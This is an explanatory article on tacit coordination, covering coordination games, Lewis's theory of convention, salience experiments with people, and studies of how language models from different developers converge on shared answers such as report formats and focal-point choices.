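# How Independently Developed AI Systems Coordinate on Shared Conventions Without Communicating

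## Choosing the same answer without conferring

Tacit coordination means making matching choices without discussing them first. For example, two friends who lose each other in a crowd may each walk to the spot where the other seems most likely to look. AI systems from different developers need tacit coordination when several ways of doing something would work equally well, as long as they all choose the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in 1960, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on it in 1969. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have worked on a version called zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with an independently developed partner at the first interaction.

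In a hypothetical example, two firms, Alder and Birch, each run an AI agent, a program that acts on its owner's behalf with little supervision. Both agents detect the same fault in a service the firms share. Each must file an incident report in JSON, XML or CSV, three common formats for structured data, any of which can hold everything an investigator needs. The investigator can merge the reports only if their formats match, and the agents cannot communicate before filing. The grid below shows Alder's choice in the rows and Birch's in the columns, with Alder's payoff first in each cell.

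| | JSON | XML | CSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| XML | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| CSV | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game, in which the players gain by making the same choice and do not care which choice it is. The standard tool for analysing such a game is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Both agents filing in JSON is an equilibrium, since an agent that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. The same is true of XML and CSV. This test rules out the six mismatched cells but does not select among the three matching ones. Alder's agent should file in XML if it expects Birch's agent to, but nothing in the grid gives it a reason to expect that.

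Studying the payoffs more closely will not help the agents choose, because the options are symmetrical. Swapping the names JSON and XML throughout the grid leaves it unchanged, so any argument from payoffs for JSON is equally an argument for XML. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that the only way of playing that ignores the names of both options and players is for everyone to choose at random with equal probabilities. With n options, a player who does this matches with probability 1/n whatever the other player does. No strategy can guarantee more, because every option has a 1/n chance of matching an opponent who randomises evenly. The two agents have three options, so they would produce a merged report one time in three on average.

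Game theorists have tried to do better by pure reasoning. The attempt culminated in John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of equilibrium selection (1988), under which the players of a symmetrical game should also randomise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) treats this as the basic flaw of the approach, because people in many such situations do converge on one option. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Random choice succeeds one time in a hundred, yet people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. The payoffs cannot explain this, so people must rely on either experience of earlier choices or salience, which means that an option stands out for reasons other than its payoff.

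### Two harder games

The three-format case is the easy kind of coordination problem because neither firm cares which format they match on. Suppose instead that the only options are JSON and XML, and that Alder's software reads JSON directly while Birch's reads XML. Each firm still prefers a match to a mismatch, but wants to match on its own format.

| | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
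| XML | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent files in its own firm's format with probability 2/3. The formats then match in only four cases out of nine, and each firm's expected payoff is 2/3. A firm would get 1 by giving way, provided its rival knew it would. If both agents could see a coin toss and used JSON for heads and XML for tails, each firm would get 3/2 on average. But the agents would need to share the coin and know which face stood for which format.

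Schelling called such situations tacit bargaining, and Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) take the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, as the simplest form. This conflict matters for AI developers because formats and test procedures that look interchangeable to an outsider often aren't to a firm that has already paid for one of them.

The stag hunt is difficult for another reason. In the original story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all go after it, but each can catch a hare alone. Here, the stag represents a new joint format that allows automatic analysis of an incident, and the hare represents each firm's private log.

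| | Joint format | Private log |
|---|---|---|
| Joint format | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Private log | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both firms agree that the top left cell is best. But an agent gets nothing if it uses the joint format and the other agent doesn't, whereas the private log is worth 1 whatever the other agent does. If p is the probability that the other agent uses the joint format, using it yields 2p on average, which is better than the private log only when p exceeds 1/2. If the private log were worth 1.5, the threshold would rise to 3/4. Two agents can therefore both want the better outcome and miss it, because each doubts that the other will use the joint format or doubts that the other expects it to.

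### Conventions and standards

Most coordination problems recur. If Alder's and Birch's agents file reports every week, a way of choosing can become established, and philosophers since Lewis have called such a thing a convention. His definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, has five conditions. Filing in JSON is a convention among a population of agents if, whenever they have an incident to report:

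1. every agent files in JSON;
2. every agent expects the others to file in JSON;
3. the agents have approximately the same preferences over all the possible combinations of formats;
4. each prefers that everyone file in JSON, so long as all the others, or all but one, do;
5. there is an alternative, say XML, which each would prefer everyone to use if all the others, or all but one, used that.

Lewis also required these facts to be common knowledge in the population, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

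Two agents that happened to choose JSON last week have matched, but they have no convention, because neither had any expectation about the other. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary, in that another format would also have worked. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical note, calls Lewis's account still arguably the received view but departs from it by dropping the requirement of a group.

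Parts of Lewis's definition are disputed. The philosopher Seumas Miller objects that hunting stag together looks like a convention but fails Lewis's test because it has no proper alternative, since someone who hunts hare does not care whether the others hunt hare too. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argue that arbitrariness comes in degrees and depends, among other things, on how likely a solution was to emerge. Their view suits report formats, which are seldom exactly equal in merit. If most developers would have arrived at JSON anyway, agreement on JSON is less arbitrary than agreement on a format that became standard by accident.

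Standards and conventions often coincide, but they are different things. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, defines a standard as a document that provides rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, reached by consensus and approved by a recognised body. It takes this definition from an international guide to standardisation. In a wider sense, a standard is any convention that someone writes down and publishes for others to adopt, such as a format specification that a single firm posts on its website. A convention can exist without a document, as when prisoners of war come to use cigarettes as money, and a committee can publish a specification that nobody follows.

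### Who has to match, and what they may share

Matching can succeed or fail at two levels. Running agents have to match in a particular encounter, such as when both are about to file a report or pass each other in a corridor. Developers have to match in their design choices, such as the training method, the default format or the meaning of a stop signal, long before the agents meet. At the developers' level, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask which learning rule independent designers should all adopt when their agents must interact in situations nobody can list in advance and the designers cannot coordinate the agents' behaviour beforehand. Their example is self-driving vehicles from several firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic every day.

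Coordination among developers does not guarantee coordination among their agents, or the reverse. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Their developers all use the same training method, but each training run settles at random on swerving left or right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. A developer can also take the decision away from the agent by building in JSON as a fixed format. Whether the reports merge then depends entirely on what the other firms built in.

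The parties at either level need not be different individuals. *Convention for One* argues that a person can have a convention with her later self. For example, a woman who wakes often at night might tip over her medicine bottle to mark that she has taken her pill. Two runs of the same agent with no shared memory are in much the same position, because each must work out what the other would do or would have meant.

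AI systems coordinate without direct communication when they exchange no messages about a choice and have no earlier agreement about it. They can still reach the same choice in several ways. Ballestero and colleagues point out that many language models (AI systems that learn from large bodies of text to produce text) train on similar data and share many design features, so two of them may both lean towards JSON even if their makers have never been in contact. Both makers may also have read the same published specification. And if an agent can see last month's reports, it can check which format the others used.

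Researchers differ over how much agents and their developers may share in advance. In the usual setup for zero-shot coordination, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes it, developers may agree on a learning rule but not on random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance elements of training, and they have no record of how other agents behave. Treutlein and colleagues would limit the agreement to high-level ideas about the learning method and forbid shared parameters and shared code. Hu and colleagues also remove the names of the options, so that an agent could tell JSON from XML only by what each one does. Ballestero and colleagues assume that the players share the names and that both know this. A good result under their assumption may depend entirely on the names, so it is not evidence about agents that meet without them.

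### Measuring agreement

To compare groups of agents, researchers need a single number for how well a group coordinates. The usual one is the agreement rate, the probability that two independently drawn agents give the same answer. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, called it the coordination index, and much of the literature still does. If n agents answer a question and m of them choose a given option, the rate is

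m(m − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all the options.

The denominator counts the ordered pairs of different agents, and the numerator counts the pairs that agree. Suppose six of ten agents choose JSON, three choose XML and one chooses CSV. There are 6 × 5 = 30 agreeing pairs for JSON, 3 × 2 = 6 for XML and none for CSV, so 36 of the 90 pairs agree, or 0.40. Subtracting 1 in each product excludes pairs of an agent with itself. Adding the squared shares would include those pairs and overstate the agreement as 0.46.

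Agents that choose evenly at random among three formats have an expected agreement rate of 0.33, so the ten agents' rate of 0.40 is a modest improvement. It could also be due to chance, since ten agents choosing at random would reach 0.40 or more about 18 per cent of the time. The expected rate falls as the number of options grows, so Aharon and colleagues multiply the agreement rate by the number of options. Random choice then scores 1 on average for any number of options, and the ten agents score 1.2.

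In a two-player game that pays 1 for a match, the agreement rate equals the average payoff. The rate overstates how often agents coordinate when more than two reports have to merge. For example, three agents drawn from the same ten all agree with probability 126/720, or 0.175.

For agents from two different groups, the agreement rate is instead calculated by multiplying the shares of the two groups that chose each option, then adding up the products. If Alder's ten agents split 6, 3 and 1 as before, and Birch's ten split 1, 3 and 6, the agreement rate is 0.40 within each firm. Between the firms it is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21, well below what random choice would achieve.

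Machine-learning researchers test for the same gap by changing an agent's partner. They pair the agent with itself or its training partner in self-play, and with an independently trained agent in cross-play. The swerving robots pass each other safely in self-play, so a developer who tested them only with their training partners would miss the crashes that happen in cross-play.

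## How salience singles out one option

The best-known evidence that people can make the same choice without communicating comes from puzzles in Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which he tried on an informal sample of respondents. In one, two people have to meet in New York City on a given day, but they have not agreed on a place and cannot reach each other. More than half of the respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when also asked for a time, almost all of them chose noon. The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York ran into Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might have chosen another place.

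In another puzzle, respondents named heads or tails, trying to match an unknown partner. Thirty-six said heads and six said tails. Two people drawn from that group would match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for players who each toss a coin.

Schelling argued that people can often match their choices if each knows that the other is trying to. Both look for a clue to what the other expects, rather than trying to predict a stranger who is choosing freely. An option that serves as such a clue is called a focal point. The clue might be an analogy, a precedent, a symmetry, an accident of layout or something the parties know about each other, and Schelling thought that finding it took more imagination than logic. Noon can serve as a focal point because it is conspicuous and unique, even though it is no better than eleven o'clock as a time to meet.

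A payoff can also make an option stand out, so *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of the experiments, uses the term "label-based focal points" for cases where the clue lies in how the players or options are described. Experimenters prefer labels because the results are easier to interpret. People who settle on an equal split of money may simply like equality, but hardly anyone prefers heads to tails strongly enough to explain Schelling's result.

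### Three kinds of salience

Mehta and colleagues distinguished three ways a person might arrive at "heads". An option has primary salience for her if it comes to mind when she has no reason to match anyone. It has secondary salience if she chooses it because she expects it to come to the other person's mind. With Schelling salience, she looks for a rule that would pick out a single option if both of them followed it, and follows that rule.

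Suppose two people each have to name a day of the year. One of them thinks first of her own birthday, which is primary salience. If her partner is her brother, she may expect him to think of his birthday and name that instead, which is secondary salience. Neither birthday helps with a stranger, but the rule "name the most famous date" leads many people to 25 December, which is Schelling salience. Ballestero and colleagues point out that Schelling salience does not have to rest on a belief about what comes to mind first, as secondary salience always does. Secondary salience can also involve further levels of beliefs about other people's beliefs. Their example is John Maynard Keynes's imaginary newspaper contest, in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose, so each has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

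To separate the first kind from the other two, Mehta and colleagues put the same questions to two groups. One group of 88 people only had to give an answer, while the other group of 90 earned a reward for matching an unknown partner's answer. The table shows the most common answer in each group and the share of people who gave it.

| Question | Picking | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
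| Any day of the year | 25 December (6%) | 25 December (44%) |
| Any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| Any colour | blue (39%) | red (59%) |
| Any flower | rose (35%) | rose (67%) |
| Heads or tails | heads (76%) | heads (87%) |

Primary salience explains most of the agreement on the coin, since three-quarters of people say heads even with no reason to match. It explains almost none of the agreement on the year. The students who were just picking scattered their answers, with 1971, a likely birth year for many of them, slightly ahead. Among those who wanted to match, 55 chose the current year, which is enough by itself to give an agreement rate of 0.37. The number and the colour are stronger evidence that people who wanted to match did not just choose the pickers' favourite, because the leading answer changed in both cases.

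People match less often on average than they do on these questions, which have striking answers. When Ballestero and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which people named a letter, a city and so on, pairs with an incentive to match agreed 31 per cent of the time, while pairs with an incentive to differ agreed only 3.5 per cent of the time. This shows that people adjust to the task. With thousands of possible answers, 31 per cent is far above chance, but it still means that a pair that needs to match would fail more often than not.

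### Two accounts of the reasoning

Economists have two main explanations for how people get from a list of labels to a shared answer. One is cognitive hierarchy theory, which keeps the usual assumption that each player does the best she can given what she expects the other to do. It sorts players by how many steps they think ahead:

1. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to her.
2. A level-1 player believes that her partner is at level 0 and chooses the option such a partner is most likely to pick.
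3. A level-2 player believes that her partner is at a lower level and chooses the best reply to that, and so on upwards.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player believes that her partner may be at any level below her own, while in the closely related level-k model she believes that her partner is exactly one level below.

In an invented example, two people must choose the same city from Venice, Paris, Rome and Leeds. Left to themselves, 40 per cent of people would pick Venice, 30 per cent Paris, 25 per cent Rome and 5 per cent Leeds. A level-1 player who knows this chooses Venice because it gives her a 40 per cent chance of a match. A level-2 player expects her partner to choose Venice, by taste or by calculation, so she chooses it too. Everyone above level 0 therefore chooses Venice, and a modest difference in people's tastes produces near-certain agreement.

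The other explanation is team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed. A team reasoner does not begin by asking what her partner will do. She asks what the two of them should do, and then does her part:

1. She lists the rules that both players could follow, given how they see the options.
2. She works out how well the pair would do if both followed each rule.
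3. She finds the best rule and follows it, trusting her partner to have done the same.

In the example, the rule "choose the city you like best" would produce a match 31.5 per cent of the time. "Choose the city most people like best" would do better only if both players agree on which city that is, and a person torn between Venice and Paris has reason to doubt that they will. "Choose the odd one out" leads to Leeds, the only one of the four that is not a famous tourist destination. A team reasoner would therefore choose Leeds, even though almost nobody picks it.

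Both theories predict that people will match more often than chance, so a high agreement rate doesn't favour either. They differ on which option people will match on. In the number question from Mehta and colleagues' experiment, the pickers favoured 7, while the coordinators favoured 1, the first positive number. This seems to support team reasoning, but cognitive hierarchy can also explain it if the coordinators wrongly believed that most people would write 1 without thinking, since 1 would then be their best reply.

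### Amsterdam and Nottingham

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, closed that gap by adding a third group. They ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham, each with 14 multiple-choice questions. Some participants picked an answer, some guessed what a randomly paired participant would pick, and the rest tried to coordinate. The guessers' answers show what people believe about pickers, and a level-1 player acts on that belief whether or not it is correct. Under cognitive hierarchy theory, coordinators should therefore favour the same answers as pickers or guessers. Team reasoning allows them to converge on an answer that is unpopular with both groups.

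The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and colleagues concluded from these results and the participants' questionnaire answers that the way people reason depends on the context of the decision. The two experiments used different questions, which could explain the different results without any difference in how Dutch and English people think.

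A later analysis of the same answers gives some idea of what the participants were responding to. Aharon and colleagues sorted the options by four cues from earlier work on focal points in computing: being the only option with some feature, being the only option without a feature that the rest share, lying in the middle, and lying at an extreme. In Amsterdam, pickers and guessers leaned towards extremes, while coordinators moved towards the option that lacked what the others had in common, and matched more often as a result. This is the Leeds pattern. In Nottingham, people used the other three cues and made little use of that one. A language model did the sorting, so the categories are rougher than the choices themselves. (Language models answering the questions did about as well as people on the Amsterdam set and clearly worse on the Nottingham one.)

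*Focal Points Revisited (2017)* considers a simpler alternative to team reasoning: people may assume that their partner will choose at random, and then choose whatever pays best against that. If a match on one option pays 2 and a match on the other pays 1, someone who assumes this will choose the first, since it is worth 1 on average and the second is worth 0.5. She finds the better outcome without thinking of herself as part of a team. This could explain much of the data from games in which the options pay different amounts, but it can't explain Schelling's coin, because heads and tails are worth the same against a partner who is equally likely to choose either.

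The split result makes it harder to predict whether two agents will match. Agents that look for the popular answer and agents that look for the odd one out may each coordinate well with their own kind but fail with each other, even though both reason sensibly about the same list.

### What a single focal point requires

The theory can be expressed with a salience function, which scores every possible match by how much it stands out. The focal point is the match with the highest score. Aharon and colleagues note that two parties are guaranteed to have the same focal point only under strong assumptions. The parties must see the same options under the same description and rank them alike, at least at the top. There must also be a single highest-scoring match or a shared way of breaking ties.

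The parties can score the options differently, as long as they rank them in the same order. If one party scores three options 10, 9 and 6 and the other scores them 100, 81 and 36, both choose the first.

Consider again the game of naming a number from 1 to 100. Suppose that Alder's agent is drawn to extremes and Birch's agent to the centre, and that they score the three leading candidates like this:

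| | 1 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's agent | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Birch's agent | 7 | 10 | 5 |

Alder's agent always names 1 and Birch's always names 50, so they never agree, although each would always agree with a copy of itself. The two agents would agree more often if they chose at random.

Thinking harder about the partner may not help them coordinate. If each agent discovers the other's habit and adapts to it, Alder's agent will name 50 and Birch's will name 1. If each also foresees that the other will adapt, both will return to their original choices. They could add the two sets of scores, which gives 17 for 1, 16 for 50 and 14 for 100, and both name 1. But this works only if each knows the other's scores and can count on the other to add them too.

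Two agents with the same preferences can still fail to match when options tie. If both favour extremes but have no preference between 1 and 100, they will match half the time. Agents that favour the centre have the same problem, because the midpoint of the range is 50.5, and 50 and 51 are equally close to it. A rule such as "if in doubt, take the smaller" would settle both cases, as long as both agents have it.

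Descriptions of the same options can differ in ways that are easy to overlook. Software that sorts the numbers from 1 to 100 as text, character by character, puts them in the order 1, 10, 100, 11, 12 and so on, ending with 99. If two agents both follow the rule of taking the last item, the one using this list will name 99 and the one using numerical order will name 100.

The earlier example of the incident reports raises all of these questions. Alphabetical order favours CSV, as does choosing the oldest of the three formats. An agent that asks which format programs most often use to exchange data today would probably choose JSON. Each rule is easy to defend, and the more such rules there are, the less an agent can infer about its partner from any one of them.

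### When the parties prefer different matches

Schelling believed that focal points would also work in games such as the battle of the sexes, because a party that insists on its own favourite risks getting nothing. "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal," he wrote. He tried a version of the coin puzzle in which matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, while matching on tails reversed the amounts. Of the 22 players who would earn more from heads, 16 chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who would earn more from tails. Pairs drawn from the two groups would match 58 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but well below the 75 per cent for the plain coin.

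In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people in Chicago to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing between two skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building. When both players would each get $100 for matching on either building, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two players would match 82 per cent of the time.

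The researchers then changed the payoffs so that a match on one building gave $100 to the first player and $101 to the second, and a match on the other building did the reverse. Only 60 per cent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If the split was the same in both roles, pairs would match 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than if the building had not been famous. The extra dollar was too little to be worth fighting over, but it gave people something to think about besides the label, and they could no longer be sure that their partner was thinking about the label either.

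The skyscraper question was hypothetical, but Crawford and colleagues found the same weakness when people played for real money with options called X and Y. When any match paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, for an expected match rate of 64 per cent. When matching on X paid the first player $5 and the second $5.10, and matching on Y paid the reverse, the rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that coin tosses would give. Most people in each role chose the option that was better for their partner. When the larger payoff rose to $6, most people in each role chose the option that was better for themselves, and the rate was 46 per cent.

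The level-k model can reproduce this reversal if a level-0 player leans slightly towards the option that pays her more, choosing it 52 per cent of the time. A level-1 player who goes along with such a partner expects 0.52 × $5 = $2.60. Holding out for her own favourite is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45 in the first game and 0.48 × $6 = $2.88 in the second. So she gives way when the difference is ten cents and holds out when it is a dollar. Two level-1 players therefore fail to coordinate in either game, because both give way in the first and both hold out in the second.

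*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that raising the stakes made people coordinate more often on the salient label when payoffs were symmetric. When payoffs were asymmetric, higher stakes made no difference, and match rates stayed close to the predictions of both the level-k model and the mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise. Higher stakes evidently make people try harder to coordinate, but the extra effort helps only if both players trust the same clue.

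Players can also use payoffs to find a match. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) studied games with three possible matches, two of which were mirror images. Suppose that the mirror-image options pay 10 to one player and 8 to the other, in opposite directions, and that the third pays 9 to each. If both players aim for one of the first two, they have no way to agree on which, so they will match half the time and earn 4.5 each on average. If they both aim for the third, each gets 9 for certain, so it is the best option for the team. It would still be the best if the first two paid 10 to each player, because half of 10 is only 5, but the players would then have to settle for less than they would each get from a match on either of the other options.

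Faillo and colleagues found that people reasoned as a team more readily when the best option for the team also gave more equal payoffs than the others, as in the first of these games, and less readily when every other option was better for both players, as in the second. This suggests that two firms that each favour their own report format could find it easier to settle on a third format that burdens both about equally than on either firm's own, even without discussion. An obscure format that both firms dislike would be harder to settle on, however much it stood out.

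Labels can still help people coordinate when their interests conflict. In an earlier experiment than the one already mentioned, Isoni and colleagues used a game that looks more like real bargaining. Two players sit on opposite sides of a table drawn on a screen, with discs worth various sums of money between them. Each player claims some of the discs without seeing the other's claims. If no disc is claimed by both, each player keeps what they claimed; otherwise both get nothing. A disc's position doesn't affect its value, but people tended to claim the discs nearer to their own side. This helped them avoid clashes even when it left one player with less than the other, although it helped less than in games where their interests did not conflict. Nearness may be a stronger cue than a famous building because each player can use it to work out which discs to leave alone. A player who would earn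 a dollar more elsewhere has no particular reason to conclude from the Sears Tower's fame that she should be the one to give way.

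## What language models from different developers find salient

Language models from different companies often give the same answer when told to match, but they sometimes fail to match on questions that look easy. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on an online forum, describes a small test of GPT-5 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), Grok 4 (xAI) and DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek). Each model received 75 short prompts, such as "An island", and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer.

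All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four named Springfield as a minor town in the USA. But Grok 4 answered "Grok" to the prompt "An AI model", and it answered "llama" to "An animal" while the others chose dogs and cats. GPT-5 matched the others most often, agreeing with an average of 1.84 of the other four models. Over all 75 prompts, a pair of models matched about 43 per cent of the time.

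One reader commented that the test had no baseline, so the models might have given the same answers without considering each other. The author replied with an extract from Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude looked for a "schelling point answer" although the instructions never used that term. But the author agreed that it would be useful to know how the models answer when they aren't asked to match. The unanimous 7 could easily be a habit, since 7 was also the most common choice among people in Mehta and colleagues' experiment who were just picking a number.

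### Separating habit from strategy

Ballestero and colleagues made the missing comparison on a much larger scale. They asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name one item in each of 12 categories, including a city, a colour, a disease, a letter and a positive number. About a third of the people only had to give a valid answer, a third had to match an unknown partner and a third had to differ from one. The models answered every question 50 times under each instruction, with no memory of earlier runs, for a total of 28,800 answers. People could earn a dollar by succeeding, while the models had only the instruction.

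The table shows the agreement rates, averaged over the 12 questions. A model's "own copy" is a separate run of the same model.

| Instruction | Two people | A model and its own copy | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Two different models that are just picking agree more often than two people who are trying to match. The 53 per cent figure may slightly overstate how well models from different developers coordinate, because some pairs came from the same company. Ballestero and colleagues corrected spelling and merged different names for the same thing before counting matches, which the forum test did not do. They collected the data in November 2025, so it includes no models released in 2026.

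As in Mehta and colleagues' experiment, the "pick" row measures habit, so a change of answers under "match" must be a response to the task. The change is clearest in the number question. When models only had to name a positive number, the most common answer was 7, at 37 per cent, and 5.8 per cent of answers were 1. When they had to match, 78.8 per cent of answers were 1. The chance that two randomly drawn answers would both be 1 therefore rose from about 0.3 per cent to about 62 per cent.

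The models mostly agreed on a car maker even without trying to match. Toyota made up 92 per cent of their answers when they were simply picking one, and 98 per cent when they were trying to match. They agreed less on a city. When picking, they mostly named Tokyo (45 per cent) or Paris (39 per cent). When trying to match, most of them dropped Tokyo but split between Paris (53 per cent) and New York (27 per cent). Two answers drawn from the whole pool would match about 36 per cent of the time when the models were picking and 37 per cent when they were trying to match. Changing their answers barely improved agreement because there was more than one good candidate for the most famous city in the world.

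Three of the 16 models agreed with their own copies less often when they had to match than when they were picking. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement fell from 89 to 79 per cent. It had given almost the same answer in every run when picking, so reconsidering its answers could lower agreement much more than raise it.

Ballestero and colleagues also had another language model classify the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. When the models were told to match, most of this reasoning concerned secondary or Schelling salience. Such reasoning was 68 percentage points more common than when they were told to pick, but copies agreed only 14 points more often. A model that writes about Schelling points, as Claude did in the forum test, has understood the task but may still give its habitual answer.

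### Where models and people part ways

On eight of the 12 questions, the models' most common matching answer differed from people's. The table shows four of those questions and two on which the groups agreed.

| Question | People trying to match | Models trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| City | New York (50%) | Paris (53%) |
| Letter | A (73%) | E (50%) |
| Month | November (36%) | January (51%) |
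| Positive number | 2 (33%) | 1 (79%) |
| Colour | blue (60%) | blue (82%) |
| Flower | rose (84%) | rose (94%) |

People probably favoured November because they took part on 24 November, much as the students in Mehta and colleagues' experiment named the current year. The models also answered in November but mostly chose January, the first month of the year. When choosing a letter, people favoured A, the first in the alphabet. The models split almost evenly between A and E, the most common letter in English text, so they coordinated worse than people on this question.

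These differences matter when a model has to match a person. Based on the most common answers, a person and a model would name the same city about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people. Ballestero and colleagues told the models in one test that their partner was "another person", and in a separate test that it was an identical copy. On average, neither instruction significantly changed how often a model's copies agreed with each other. This result doesn't show whether models told they are playing with a person move towards the answers people give.

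### Choosing from a list

A model asked to name any city must recall one, but a model given a list can also choose by how the options relate to each other or by their order. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main comparison used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) and GPT-oss (OpenAI) families. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders.

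The seven models, taken as a mixed group, agreed more than people did when asked only to pick an option. Their weakness on the Nottingham questions, mentioned earlier, appeared when they had to match each other's choices. The Llama and Qwen families look better when each is scored separately. The scores below are agreement rates multiplied by the number of options, so random choice would score 1.

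| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Within a family, the models matched each other's answers about as well as people did or better, even on the Nottingham questions. They did worse than people when Aharon and colleagues pooled the families. The researchers found that models from one family give less varied answers, which helps them agree with each other but not with models from other families. This resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play.

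People and models also responded to different features of the options. On the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B, the largest of the OpenAI models in the test, tended to choose the option in the middle of the range, while people drew on several cues. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000, the only year outside the cluster and the one with the most zeros. Many models chose 1979, the only prime number on the list. Choosing the only prime is a sensible rule, but few people would notice that 1979 is prime.

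Another question offered five times of the week to choose from. People trying to anticipate a partner overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models tended to split between two options. Aharon and colleagues then changed the prompt to tell each model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, and that it should choose what the two of them would like to do or have as people from that place. Nearly all the answers became Saturday night, and the score rose to 4.74 out of 5. Across the whole Nottingham set, this prompt raised the Llama models' score from 2.50 to 2.66 and the Qwen models' from 2.14 to 2.31, and it brought the mixed group's score level with people's or above it.

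The prompt changed several things at once, including telling the model that its partner is human, so the gain may not come from culture alone. Ballestero and colleagues found that this information made little difference by itself, which is some reason to credit the cultural hint, although they used different questions. A harder problem for independent developers is that every model in the test received the same hint. Developers who cannot confer would each have to decide whether to add such a hint and which city to name, which is a new coordination problem.

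The cultural prompt also failed on some questions, such as a choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who wanted to match favoured Florida, which is famous for its beaches and theme parks, while the models tended to pick whichever place came first in their list. When a different prompt recommended an option entirely unlike the others, the models switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They then scored 2.86 on the matching task, almost the same as people's 2.88. But a person and a model would rarely have matched, because people had settled on Florida and the models on Ontario.

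Longer reasoning did not clearly help models coordinate. OpenAI's GPT-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, and Aharon and colleagues found no clear gain from the higher settings and sometimes a loss. At the higher settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis, found no decisive reason for any option, and chose the first one on the list because its partner might do the same. That rule does no better than random choice when each partner's list is shuffled separately. Ballestero and colleagues found a similar result with open questions, where models that reason at length before answering matched about as often as models that do not.

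Models did better in a game where players could use positions on a board to coordinate. Aharon and colleagues used a version of the bargaining game with discs in which both players assign every disc to one player or the other. If the two assignments agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both players lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded choices by students, behaved much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player. Its human partners lost fewer points on disputed discs and earned 32.0 points on average, compared with 18.8 for the partners of the smaller GPT-oss-20B, though the two models themselves each earned about 28.5.

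### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers are when they are longer than a single word. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They reported on 25 of the models in detail.

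Jiang and colleagues compared the answers by turning each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that software calculates so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Some answers shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the researchers saw two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other comparing it to a weaver.

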